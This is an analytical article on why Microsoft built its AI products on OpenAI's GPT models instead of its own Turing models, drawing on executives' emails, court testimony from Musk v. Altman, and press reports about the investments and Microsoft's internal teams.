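# Why Microsoft relied on OpenAI rather than its own Turing models

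## The Turing models and Microsoft's deals with OpenAI

Between 2019 and 2023 Microsoft invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory behind ChatGPT, and built its main AI products on OpenAI's GPT models. For most of that time Microsoft also had its own large language models, named the Turing models after the mathematician Alan Turing, which it used in its Bing search engine and Office programs. Its reliance on OpenAI came from two decisions. The first was in July 2019, when Microsoft committed its first billion dollars to OpenAI. Microsoft's first very large text-writing model, Turing-NLG, came out the following February, so in 2019 the company was not yet choosing between finished products. The second decision, made over the period from 2020 to 2023, was which of the two families of models to offer customers.

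Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, led the company into the partnership with OpenAI. Scott and Amy Hood, the finance chief, asked the board for the first billion dollars. Peter Lee heads Microsoft Research.

### What the Turing models were

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Saurabh Tiwary, who ran the Turing team, explained in *Direct Line with Saurabh Tiwary* (2022), an interview with Microsoft's venture fund M12, that the model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the end of the text, and predicting again from the longer text. Repeating this enough times produces an email or a story. The model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and people usually describe a model's size by how many it has. Training and running a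 big model takes a great deal of compute (processing power), mostly from graphics chips (GPUs).

Generative models, such as the GPT series, write text. Tiwary distinguished them from representation models, which convert a piece of text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search engine can then match a question to a page that answers it in different words. The Turing family included both kinds, but Tiwary said in 2022 that representation models did most of the industrial work. So much of what the Turing models did for Microsoft was different from the text generation that made GPT-3 famous.

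Accounts differ on when the programme began. M12's short biography, *Dr. Saurabh Tiwary*, says Tiwary founded it in 2015 and set up the first significant batch of GPUs. Rangan Majumder, a manager in the search and AI group inside Bing, said on a Microsoft Research (2020) podcast that it started in about 2016. Business Insider, in an October 2021 article excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft's Project Turing is Building AI to Rival Google and Open AI*, gave the date as 2017. The three dates may refer to different stages of the same effort.

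Majumder explained the motive more clearly. Bing's users had begun typing whole questions, such as one about the minimum age for fishing in Washington, where they once typed "fishing license". The words in a question often do not appear in its answer, so keyword matching failed, and the team tried neural networks across the whole web instead. Managers assigned ten people from a search team of about a hundred to work on large transformers, the type of neural network behind both the Turing and the GPT models. Within a few months, to the team's surprise, those ten had shipped a bigger improvement than everything the rest of the team had done, and the whole team switched to transformers.

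Majumder's group reported up to Kevin Scott, who had reviewed AI work across Microsoft, found several teams doing much the same thing, and pushed for a few of them to build large models for everyone. In the article that Slashdot excerpted, Ali Alvi, a program manager on Project Turing, credited Scott with assembling the Turing team and urging it to make its models exponentially larger. Scott was also one of the two main advocates of the OpenAI investment, even though he had an in-house team to call on.

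The models got larger. On Microsoft Research's podcast, Majumder recalled that three years earlier the group's biggest model had perhaps ten million parameters. Turing-NLG, announced in February 2020, had 17 billion. It was the largest published language model at the time and, as VentureBeat noted, ten times the size of OpenAI's GPT-2. Microsoft trained it on 256 GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Microsoft Trains Turing-NLG, World’s Largest Transformer Language Model*. The public could not try it, but Microsoft's announcement, *Turing-NLG*, offered a private demonstration to a small group of academics. In October 2021 Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a successor, Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG), with 530 billion parameters. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) points out that this was three times as many as GPT-3 had. Size is a poor guide to how well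 these models performed, though.

Most customers used the Turing models without knowing it. Microsoft's *Introducing the next wave of AI at Scale innovations in Bing*, published in September 2020, describes several uses in search. Turing-NLG completed whole phrases as users typed long searches, where Bing had previously completed only the current word. A generative model produced question-and-answer pairs from billions of documents for the "People Also Ask" box, and a multilingual representation model supplied direct answers in more than 100 languages. Phrase completion ideally required a new prediction at every keystroke, so engineers had to compress the model to keep the cost down.

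Other teams also used the models. By October 2020, according to Microsoft's list of milestones, *AI at Scale*, a Turing representation model was powering features in Word, Outlook and Teams. Tiwary's list for M12 in March 2022 added SharePoint search, features of the Edge browser and machine translation. Microsoft counted more than 80 business and consumer uses for its large models as a whole. It also had a few outside customers, including AvePoint, a software company that used a Turing model to write quizzes from teachers' course material. Nearly all of this work improved products that people already used, and there was no Turing product that a customer would have asked for by name.

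### The deals, from 2016 to 2023

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Amazon's cloud business among its donors. The day it started, Nadella wrote to colleagues, "Did we get called to participate?" GeekWire found the email among court exhibits. Microsoft's own cloud business, Azure, which rents out computing power, was well behind Amazon's.

In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of Azure computing for $10 million, provided that OpenAI would "evangelize" Azure. Elon Musk, then OpenAI's co-chair, wrote that the condition "made me feel nauseous", and Microsoft dropped it, GeekWire reported from the email thread. The final price is unclear. According to that report, OpenAI paid $50 million without conditions, but a later GeekWire article quotes a different email in which OpenAI's Sam Altman described a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft over three years. Altman's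 description fits better with Nadella's statement in court, reported by the California local news site Piedmont Exedra, that the relationship began as a loss-leader, with Microsoft discounting its services in the hope of some marketing benefit. Microsoft won a prominent customer for its new GPU service but acquired no rights to anything OpenAI made. When OpenAI asked for much more computing in 2017, Microsoft declined and OpenAI took the project to Google.

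In July 2019, Microsoft made a much larger deal with OpenAI. It agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion. In exchange, it became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and obtained a licence to use its technology commercially. Beneath its nonprofit, OpenAI had by then created a "capped profit" company that could take investors' money. Investors could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

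OpenAI (2019) promised to license Microsoft only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". OpenAI described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system able to master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. Until 2025, Microsoft would have had no claim to such a system if OpenAI had built one.

It is hard to tell from the $1 billion total how much Microsoft was risking. SiliconANGLE (2019) reported OpenAI's Greg Brockman as saying that the investment was cash, not Azure credit. But according to *Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI*, Nadella told the New York Times that Microsoft might pay the money out over a decade or more. Much of it would return to Microsoft as OpenAI bought computing from Azure. In an email to Nadella and Scott a week before the announcement, quoted by GeekWire, Hood wrote that the cap on Microsoft's return was "larger than 90% of public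 companies" and doubted that it was "terribly constraining". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected its spending on Azure to be worth far more to Microsoft than the capped return.

Microsoft's investment also gave it a veto over some of OpenAI's decisions. Under the partnership agreement, OpenAI needed its investors' consent for "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Consent required a majority of investors, weighted by how much each had invested. Microsoft had invested 85% of the total, so it could block any such decision alone. It had no seat on OpenAI's board and could not tell the laboratory what to research. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's share of the capital had at one point reached 98% and that the company had never refused a request, according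 to GeekWire.

In September 2020 Microsoft announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's new model with 175 billion parameters. GeekWire explained at the time that only Microsoft had access to GPT-3's code and underlying advances, so only Microsoft could build the model directly into its own software. The word "exclusive" still puzzled people, because OpenAI kept the right to sell the technology and went on selling access to anyone it approved. It sold this access through an API, which let developers' programs send text to the model and receive text back without giving developers the model itself. OpenAI (2020) assured those developers that the licence would change nothing for them. The companies did not disclose the price or the other terms. From late 2021 Microsoft also sold access to GPT-3 through its Azure OpenAI Service, at first by invitation.

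Microsoft's next investment in OpenAI stayed secret for nearly two years. In February 2021 Altman wrote to Microsoft's negotiators that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet", and in March the two sides closed a deal for up to $2 billion, according to GeekWire. The public learned of it only in January 2023, when a Microsoft blog post mentioned "previous investments in 2019 and 2021" in passing (Microsoft, 2023). Press coverage from those years is therefore a little misleading. Business Insider presented Project Turing in October 2021 as Microsoft's effort to rival Google and OpenAI, but Microsoft had agreed seven months earlier to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI.

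The same January 2023 post announced the largest deal as a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" without giving the sum, which was $10 billion. Microsoft agreed to build more supercomputers for OpenAI and run all of OpenAI's computing on Azure, and said it would deploy OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products. Piedmont Exedra reported that, over the course of the three investments, Microsoft had also gained the right to place 20 of its full-time employees inside OpenAI. This gave Microsoft a way to learn how the models were made, in addition to permission to use them.

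A memo to Microsoft's board that month projected a roughly sevenfold return of $92 billion on the $13 billion total investment. A footnote showed the figure rising by 20% a year from 2025. Nadella confirmed the numbers in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero, according to GeekWire. Wetter put Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI, including the investments, data centres and hosting, at more than $100 billion by June 2026.

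The companies have since rewritten these terms twice. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, with no cap on its return, and rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and OpenAI became free to sell its products through any cloud provider.

### Where the evidence comes from

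Very little of this was public when it happened. The most direct evidence on the 2019 decision is an email that Scott sent to Nadella and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates that June. It became public, with passages blacked out, in the US government's antitrust case against Google.

Most of the rest surfaced in Musk v. Altman. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission, and later added Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of aiding the breach. GeekWire reviewed more than 200 documents from the case and cautioned that the exhibits were a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. Some figures are redacted, including what OpenAI's 2017 request would have cost. The dispute was about a charity and its donors, so neither side had much reason to file documents comparing Turing-NLG with GPT-3.

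Nadella, Scott and Wetter testified under oath, but as executives of a company on trial. Microsoft's lawyer Russell Cohen later told Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that one of the defence's themes was that Microsoft had been "a responsible partner". Testimony that Microsoft took bold risks on a struggling laboratory suited that theme. An email from 2019 therefore deserves more weight as evidence of motive than a recollection from 2026. Press reports fill some of the remaining gaps, but they often rely on unnamed sources, and readers cannot check what those sources knew or wanted.

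The trial lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The judge agreed, and the claim against Microsoft failed along with the others (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. Because the jury decided the case on the filing deadline, its verdict doesn't show whether the executives' account of the partnership is accurate.

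## Why Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella chose OpenAI

### Doubts in 2017 and 2018

Eighteen months before Microsoft committed its first billion dollars to OpenAI, Nadella and Scott doubted that Microsoft was getting much out of OpenAI. Their emails from that time became evidence in Musk v. Altman, and PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now, but back in 2018 thought* has the longest published extracts.

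The thread began in August 2017, when Nadella congratulated Altman on the success of OpenAI's AI player at Dota 2, a competitive video game. Altman soon wrote back, proposing to move on to matches between teams of five. He thought this would need about $300 million of Azure computing at list prices, and OpenAI could pay for only some of it.

Microsoft was already losing money on OpenAI, which paid $0.24 per GPU hour when the list price was $1.15. Brett Tanzer, an executive on the thread, wrote that Microsoft had projected a $15 million loss over three years on the 2016 deal, and that OpenAI would use up its allowance in half that time. Jason Zander, a cloud executive, calculated that the new request would cost Microsoft about $150 million more than the existing contract (a figure redacted in earlier court filings) and called it "a non-starter". Zander would have accepted a smaller loss as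 a marketing expense, because he expected Altman's and Musk's fame to help Azure.

Altman then offered a cheaper deal, in which OpenAI would work with Microsoft's Xbox business and share its technology and intellectual property in exchange for more sponsorship of the Dota research. According to PC Gamer, the Xbox team was interested, but not enough to pay for the $35–50 million in Azure credits that OpenAI wanted. So Microsoft passed up an early chance at OpenAI's technology for at most a twentieth of what it invested in 2019. But the technology was different then. Altman was proposing to use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, in games.

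In January 2018 the executives discussed OpenAI again. In an email quoted in Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026), Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it could help Microsoft get ahead. He thought OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams. But Microsoft was only renting it hardware at a discount and wasn't getting any of what OpenAI learned.

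Scott was harsher. He was "highly skeptical" that AGI was close and complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and had seen no immediate breakthrough either. Shum described its work on games and on robots that learned by observation, but didn't mention language models.

Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft scientist, disliked OpenAI's goal. He suspected that it wanted to show how AI could "crush humans", in line with Musk's warnings about the technology. Horvitz had suggested to Greg Brockman that they work together on AI that extends human intellect, but he sensed little interest, GeekWire reported.

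The executives kept talking mainly because of Amazon. Tanzer had noticed OpenAI's people visiting the Seattle area, where Amazon has its headquarters. Scott feared that OpenAI would leave "in a huff" and disparage Azure, though he wasn't sure its goodwill was worth the price. In Zander's worst case, OpenAI would move to Amazon's cloud and produce "some big new innovation" there. He argued that Microsoft should walk away only if it was convinced OpenAI would never create anything of unique value to its cloud partner.

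These emails concern a discount on computing that Microsoft decided not to extend. They don't show that fear of Amazon was the reason for the later investment, although some coverage says it was. By 2019, Scott was worried about Google rather than Amazon.

### Scott's email of June 2019

Scott changed his mind about OpenAI gradually. He testified in 2026 that when OpenAI pitched its commercial plans to Microsoft in early 2018, he worried that the talks would be "a big distraction". Both companies were behind Google, and OpenAI had recently left Azure for Google's cloud. Later in 2018, Scott had dinner with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive. According to GeekWire's report of the testimony, he learned there that OpenAI was raising $500 million, that Altman would run it full time, and that Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member, was investing. These facts concerned OpenAI's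 business prospects, and Microsoft still had to make technical, financial and legal checks.

Scott gave his technical reasons for choosing OpenAI in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email exchange from 12 June 2019. He was writing to Nadella and to Bill Gates, who wanted Microsoft to build its own AI instead.

Scott began by admitting that he had been "highly dismissive" of OpenAI and of Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, while they competed to produce impressive game-playing programs. "That was a mistake," he wrote. The laboratories had built large computing systems for that work and then used them to train language models that Microsoft could not easily reproduce. Their ambition was also driving the design of data centres, chips, networks and programming tools. The Dota project had looked like a stunt in 2018, but it now seemed to have given OpenAI practice in large-scale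 training.

Scott then examined the gap between Microsoft and Google in training models and became "very, very worried". His main example was BERT-large, a Google representation model with 340 million parameters, of the kind that Bing needed for search. Microsoft already knew the design and only had to train a copy, but this still took about six months because its infrastructure was not good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months when Microsoft started, so by the time Microsoft had its copy, Google had had a year to put BERT into products and start on larger models.

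Scott thought BERT-like models were already improving Google's products. Google had just gained 10 percentage points on one of Microsoft's measures of how well rival search engines answered questions, and he attributed the gain to these models. He also thought Gmail's automatic sentence completion was getting "scarily good".

In the last readable part of the email, Scott wrote that Microsoft had very smart machine learning staff in its Bing, vision and speech teams. But those teams' deep learning groups, which trained large neural networks, were very small, and their ambitions had "also been constrained". This fits Rangan Majumder's recollection that Bing first assigned ten people to transformers. More money would not solve the problem quickly, because the groups would still have to learn to work at a larger scale. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition"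 in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood that evening. He told her it explained why he wanted to do the deal and why "we will then ensure our infra folks execute". So he expected Microsoft to fix its own infrastructure as well as invest in OpenAI.

In the public parts of the email, Scott compared Microsoft with Google and criticised Microsoft's infrastructure and the size of its teams. He named OpenAI only once in the body, as one of three ambitious laboratories, and did not claim that it had better language models than Microsoft. He may have made that claim elsewhere in the email, since most of it is still secret, including all of the last two pages.

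Scott was also arguing for a deal that Gates opposed, which gave him a reason to make Microsoft's position look bleak. Nadella could have checked with the engineers whether they had spent six months on BERT-large, but "multiple years behind" was a looser judgement. Eight months later Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, which had fifty times as many parameters as BERT-large, so on model size at least it caught up faster than Scott had implied.

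### The case to the board

In a memo to Microsoft's board the same month, Scott and Hood again warned that Google had pulled ahead using its own training infrastructure while Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. GeekWire reported that Scott wrote in an appendix that without OpenAI, Microsoft faced "gaps in experience and talent" that would make building its own programme "time-consuming and risky".

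Scott's point to the board was that building such models alone would take Microsoft longer and might fail, not that the company was unable to do it. He gave much the same reason five years later in an interview with the business newsletter Stratechery, saying that Microsoft had "two or three options" in 2019 and that he and Nadella judged OpenAI the fastest. Speed is the best supported of the reasons the two men have given, because Scott gave it both in 2019 and afterwards.

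In the memo, Scott also argued that Azure needed a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose demands would push the cloud to its limits and show Microsoft what it needed to build. Google already had this advantage.

Engineers train a large model by dividing the calculation among thousands of GPUs. At certain points the GPUs must exchange results, and none can continue until the exchange is complete, so a slow network delays every chip. The whole system also has to keep running for weeks. Nidhi Chappell, who headed product for this part of Azure, explained in a 2023 Microsoft feature that the company could not simply buy a lot of GPUs and connect them. Even the suppliers of the chips and networking equipment had never tested them at the scale OpenAI needed. Microsoft learned by building for OpenAI, then sold the same kind of system to other customers.

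In principle, the Turing team could have been this demanding customer. Phil Waymouth, who helped negotiate the OpenAI deal, said in the same feature that Microsoft was building similar systems for its internal teams, but that the work with OpenAI was much larger. Scott's email suggests this was because the internal teams were small and had not been asking for anything on that scale.

This argument also addressed Nadella's complaint of January 2018 that Microsoft was renting out chips and learning nothing from it. Under the 2019 deal, Microsoft would learn how to build AI supercomputers and get a licence to OpenAI's technology. Within six months the two companies had built their first supercomputer together, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3.

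Outsiders knew none of this when Microsoft announced the investment, and Fortune (2019) reported that the deal puzzled some observers. One pointed out that Microsoft already had one of the world's most respected private research institutions. But Scott's complaint wasn't about a lack of good researchers. *How Microsoft's Stumbles Led to Its OpenAI Alliance* (McLaughlin and Holmes) cites three employees who said Microsoft had also been slow to turn its AI research into products, while Google's AI groups appeared to produce far more value.

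### The money from Azure

In her email of 14 July 2019, Hood's reason was the Azure revenue she expected if OpenAI succeeded. This was a reason to choose an outside laboratory regardless of the quality of its models, because an in-house team would also have used Azure's chips but would not have been a paying customer.

Her forecast is still hard to judge. Michael Wetter testified that the partnership had brought Microsoft about $9.5 billion in direct revenue by March 2025. The Information, according to GeekWire, put Microsoft's revenue from the partnership at more than $30 billion for 2023 to 2025, counting Azure rentals, sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistants and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments. Both figures are well below the $100 billion or more that Wetter said Microsoft would have spent by June 2026, though much of that went on data centres that will earn money for years.

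OpenAI also brought Azure other customers, a benefit Hood had left out of her argument. Nadella told Stratechery in 2024 that companies such as Shopify and Spotify, which had not used Azure before, came to it for OpenAI's models.

### Reasons they gave later

Nadella's deposition in the Musk case contains the explanation most directly related to OpenAI's models. According to GeekWire, he testified that he and Scott drove the decision to invest because they had concluded that OpenAI's research on transformers and large language models was more promising than other approaches at the time. He said this under oath, but years later, when the approach was known to have worked. The public parts of the 2019 documents don't make the same claim about OpenAI in particular. Nadella's account is still plausible, because Scott did write that language models made him take the leading laboratories seriously.

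Nadella gave a slightly different account in 2024, telling Stratechery that OpenAI was more convinced than anyone else, "even including people inside Microsoft", that using far more compute would produce better models. Scott added that by 2019 Microsoft had a fairly clear idea of the scaling laws, the regular way models improve with more data, parameters and compute. The 2019 email also partly supports this account. In it, Scott admired the scale of the laboratories' ambition and thought Microsoft's own teams lacked it, but he did not mention scaling laws in the parts that are public.

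Nadella seems to have become fully convinced only after the first investment. In a June 2023 interview with Wired, quoted in OnMSFT's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella discusses his “eureka moment” with AI* (2023), he said that GPT-3 made him "a believer". It had become good at writing code although it was not trained only on code. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, so it cannot explain the 2019 decision, but it may well explain why Microsoft licensed the model in September 2020 and invested again in 2021. Asked what led him to commit fully, Nadella described GPT-4 translating Persian poetry, which he had dreamt of reading since his childhood in Hyderabad. He felt that it kept a depth of meaning that earlier translation software had lost.

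In the same interview, Nadella explained why Microsoft had not relied on its Turing models. According to OnMSFT, he said that Microsoft preferred building on one platform to training five foundation models (large general models that many products can use). OpenAI would develop the model, and Microsoft would provide the tools around it and take responsibility for safety.

Scott explained the reasoning more fully to Stratechery. Under the older approach, a company like Microsoft might have a hundred teams, each collecting its own data, training its own model and improving it from its own users' feedback. A large language model can do many jobs, so the company can pay for one big training effort and use the result everywhere. Scott said Microsoft had been spending substantially on AI before the deal, but had spread the money over too many projects.

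Sharing one model across products also reduced running costs. On an earnings call in October 2023, Nadella said that ChatGPT, Bing Chat and all of Microsoft's Copilots "share the same model", and that this helped the company make fuller use of its equipment, CRN's *Microsoft Q1 2023 Earnings* reported. A GPU running the shared model can serve whichever product is busy, whereas separate models would leave some chips idle. By May 2024, however, Nadella was describing a Copilot that combined OpenAI's GPT-4o with other models, including Phi, a family of small models that Microsoft had developed itself.

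The argument for one shared model does not fully explain why Nadella and Scott chose OpenAI. Scott had already pushed for a few teams to build large models for all of Microsoft, and a single Turing model in every product would have brought the same savings. Nadella and Scott must also have believed that OpenAI's model was better than anything Microsoft could train, or that it would be ready sooner.

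## The case for building in-house and the fear of dependence

### Gates's objection

Bill Gates thought Microsoft should train its own models. According to GeekWire, Nadella said in his deposition that Gates was clear in "wanting us to just do our own" and opposed betting so much on an outside laboratory. In a later interview, quoted in Business Chief's *Why Bill Gates Warned Microsoft's CEO Over OpenAI Investment*, Nadella instead recalled Gates predicting "you're going to burn this billion dollars", because OpenAI was a nonprofit.

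Gates may well have held both views, but they are different objections. He could have thought OpenAI was a sound investment and still wanted Microsoft's own engineers to do the work. Both accounts come from Nadella, years after the bet had succeeded, and a sceptical founder makes the bet look bolder. The directors apparently needed little persuading, since Nadella said in the same interview that it was "not that hard" to convince people.

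Neither account gives Gates's reasoning in any detail, but Scott's email of June 2019 contains a good argument for building in-house. Microsoft could have fixed every weakness he listed on its own, and the success of Bing's first ten transformer engineers gave it reason to expect a lot from a bigger group with more GPUs. Microsoft would also have owned the resulting model outright, whereas its licence from OpenAI excluded AGI and OpenAI could sell the same technology to anyone else.

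Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, admires the OpenAI deal. But he told GeekWire in 2024 that some people in any company will say "give me that $10 billion and see what we do with it", and called this "a perfectly rational thing to argue".

The case for building in-house is weakest on whether Microsoft's scientists would have spent the money on the right thing. Eric Horvitz attended one of the first technical meetings with OpenAI, where its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, sketched on a whiteboard how the laboratory would build AGI. Horvitz told GeekWire that OpenAI seemed to be attempting things that were perhaps unrealistic and "not as scientifically based". But he also admitted that Microsoft's researchers "hadn't fully grokked yet the power of the scale", meaning they had not thought hard about how far the same methods would go with more data and computation.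 Horvitz had no obvious reason to exaggerate this failing in his own organisation. His criticism applies less well to the Turing team, which was making its models bigger very quickly.

### One supercomputer, not two

In May 2026 Nadella testified in court that the investment had diverted scarce computing resources from Microsoft's in-house AI groups, because the company could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. According to GeekWire, he called the investment a "one-way door", meaning a decision that is hard to reverse. "We were outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP [intellectual property] development," he said, and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI".

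The first supercomputer Microsoft built with OpenAI was far larger than anything the Turing team is known to have used by then. Scott testified that it combined 10,000 GPUs, according to a Digital Today report based on CNBC's coverage. Microsoft had trained Turing-NLG on 256. The real difference in resources was probably smaller than these figures suggest, because 10,000 is the size of a whole machine and 256 is the number of GPUs used in a single training run.

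Nadella's testimony matters for any later comparison of the models. If Microsoft's leaders gave OpenAI the compute in 2019 and the in-house models then fell behind, the gap doesn't prove that they were right to choose OpenAI, because the choice caused some of the gap. It's hard to say how much, because the coverage of the testimony doesn't mention how many GPUs the Turing team asked for or whether anyone refused the request.

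It is also unclear why Microsoft "couldn't" build two machines. The limit may have been money, chips or engineers who knew how to do it. Five years later the company spent $19 billion on capital expenditure in a single quarter, so by then lack of money would not have prevented it from building a second machine. Nadella also had a reason to stress the sacrifice, because it supported Microsoft's defence.

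### Nadella's emails about IBM and Nvidia

Nadella worried about dependence on OpenAI well before the Musk v. Altman trial. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion in OpenAI, he wrote to senior colleagues, "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft", as quoted in People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*.

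Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI* recounts how IBM hired Microsoft, then a little-known company, in the 1980s to supply the DOS operating system for its personal computers. The contract let Microsoft keep the rights to the software and do business with other computer makers. DOS spread widely, and Microsoft went on to sell Windows to the whole industry. In Nadella's comparison, Microsoft would supply the machines, as IBM had, while OpenAI kept the software and sold it to everyone. OpenAI was already doing this on a small scale through its API.

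Nadella was blunter in another email shown at the trial. He complained that Microsoft was a very thin layer on top of Nvidia, whose chips it was buying, while OpenAI held all the intellectual property. He saw no sense in spending so much without Microsoft controlling its own destiny. He was overstating the problem a little, because Microsoft had held an exclusive licence to GPT-3 since 2020, though having the licence did not mean Microsoft knew how to build the next model.

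These emails are the best evidence that the case for building in-house was serious. Nadella wrote the IBM email privately, seven months before ChatGPT came out and long before Musk sued. Microsoft already had MT-NLG by then. Yet in the published extracts Nadella doesn't propose using a Turing model instead, and nine months after the IBM email Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI. He seems to have treated dependence as a reason to get better terms from OpenAI rather than to leave.

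### The safeguards and how well they worked

Nadella testified that, to protect Microsoft, he had wanted it to have access to the intellectual property the partnership produced and to keep building its own knowledge. According to Digital Today, he said the intellectual property rights mattered so much because Microsoft had given up opportunities to develop the technology itself. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026) reports his testimony that these rights did not include control of OpenAI.

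For the second protection, Microsoft relied on the staff it could place inside OpenAI and on what its engineers learned from building the supercomputers. It was limited in what it could do with this knowledge. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI division, described the company to Fortune (2025) as "free to pursue our own superintelligence" only after the contract changed in October 2025.

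The arrangement was tested in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and most of the laboratory's employees threatened to quit. Nadella told New York magazine afterwards that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability", as quoted in The American Bazaar's trial coverage.

Microsoft's actions that weekend suggest that the rights were not enough. It prepared a new subsidiary within hours and offered to hire Altman and key members of his team. Nadella confirmed in his deposition that taking on OpenAI's staff would have cost roughly $25 billion. That is almost twice what Microsoft had invested in the company. He said the worst outcome would have been for those people to join a competitor. Microsoft could have kept running GPT-4 without them, but it evidently doubted that it could replace them.

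The AGI clause also put Microsoft's access to new OpenAI technology at risk. In a May 2024 Bloomberg column republished by Advisor Perspectives, Parmy Olson pointed out that OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and so could cut Microsoft off as suddenly as it had fired Altman. Olson thought this made Nadella's efforts to build powerful models internally "all the more reasonable".

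Microsoft's AI products at first "hinged almost entirely on OpenAI", Holmes wrote in *How Microsoft is Trying to Lessen Its Addiction to OpenAI*. In Tech Brew's *Where Microsoft and OpenAI stand now* (2025), Jason Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said Microsoft's own models lagged those of Google and Amazon, and blamed the company's reliance on OpenAI.

Azure's sales also depended on OpenAI. Digital Today reported that about 45% of Microsoft's contracted but not yet earned commercial revenue was linked to OpenAI at the end of 2025. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) covered an analysis of Microsoft's filings that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. In 2019 Amy Hood had counted OpenAI's spending on Azure as the main attraction of the deal. But in June 2026 Nadella told Stratechery that a large cloud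 business could not rely on a single model company as its main customer, because such companies would eventually build their own infrastructure (summarised in Chinese in 卜, *微软CEO深度访谈*).

### How Microsoft's researchers fared

In December 2022 Peter Lee briefed Nadella and his deputies on Microsoft's tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Lee said the researchers were amazed by how well it understood conversation and saw in it "sparks" of artificial general intelligence. Lee later told The Information that Nadella cut him off and said, "OpenAI built this with 250 people. Why do we have Microsoft Research at all?" Microsoft Research had 1,500 people and had worked on AI for decades.

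Nadella's comparison was unfair, though his frustration was understandable. Microsoft Research covered many fields besides language models. OpenAI's 250 people also had supercomputers that Microsoft had built for them, while Nadella later testified that Microsoft's own teams had gone short of compute. The closest in-house rival to GPT-4 came from the Turing team, which had grown out of Bing rather than Lee's organisation.

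Six months later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Microsoft's internal AI team was dealing with budget cuts and limited access to OpenAI's technology. Ars Technica covered the report in an article reposted by HKCERT. Saxena's *There's trouble in AI paradise as Microsoft and OpenAI butt heads* adds that some employees felt the company was overlooking in-house projects in favour of OpenAI, which remained free to work with Microsoft's rivals. Both articles retell the same Journal report, so they don't corroborate each other. Neither gives the size of the cuts or names the Turing team. If the report about access is right, it weakens Nadella's second safeguard, because staff can't learn much from a model they aren't allowed to examine.

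Olson wrote that scientists in the research division were "rankled about being shoved aside", and that Nadella berated them in the summer of 2023 for falling behind Google. In GeekWire's 2024 interview, Horvitz acknowledged the feeling, saying that whenever Microsoft makes an acquisition or a partnership, people ask, "Well, why not us?"

People in the cloud business complained too. In early 2024, Business Insider interviewed insiders about the AI Platform team, led by Eric Boyd, which sold AI services to Azure's customers. A former executive, whose remarks were repeated in IBTimes UK's *Insiders Worry Microsoft's AI Future Hitched To OpenAI's Wagon*, described the old Azure AI group as "basically just tech support for OpenAI" rather than a source of innovation. The former executive said that once-prominent products, including Azure Cognitive Search and a service for building chatbots, had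 vanished. Some executives who had worked on in-house AI projects left.

Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the company had moved these services to other groups, renamed them or folded them into larger products. On the broader charge, he said of the AI tools reaching customers, "We're the ones delivering this." The same former executive conceded that the new approach was "a good business strategy". The complaint was about the engineers' work, and a company can profit from a strategy that makes that work less interesting.

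In 2024, GeekWire asked Microsoft whether it was outsourcing long-term AI research to OpenAI. Microsoft said it saw no such risk and cited MT-NLG and its small Phi models as examples of its own work. But MT-NLG was three years old by then, so it was weak evidence of current work on large models like OpenAI's.

### What in-house research had delivered

Nadella had repeatedly told colleagues that Microsoft was not turning its AI research into services fast enough, a person with direct knowledge told The Information. He had some grounds for the complaint, since a group of Microsoft's AI researchers had told him that Google and Apple were ahead in using certain kinds of AI in major products such as voice assistants.

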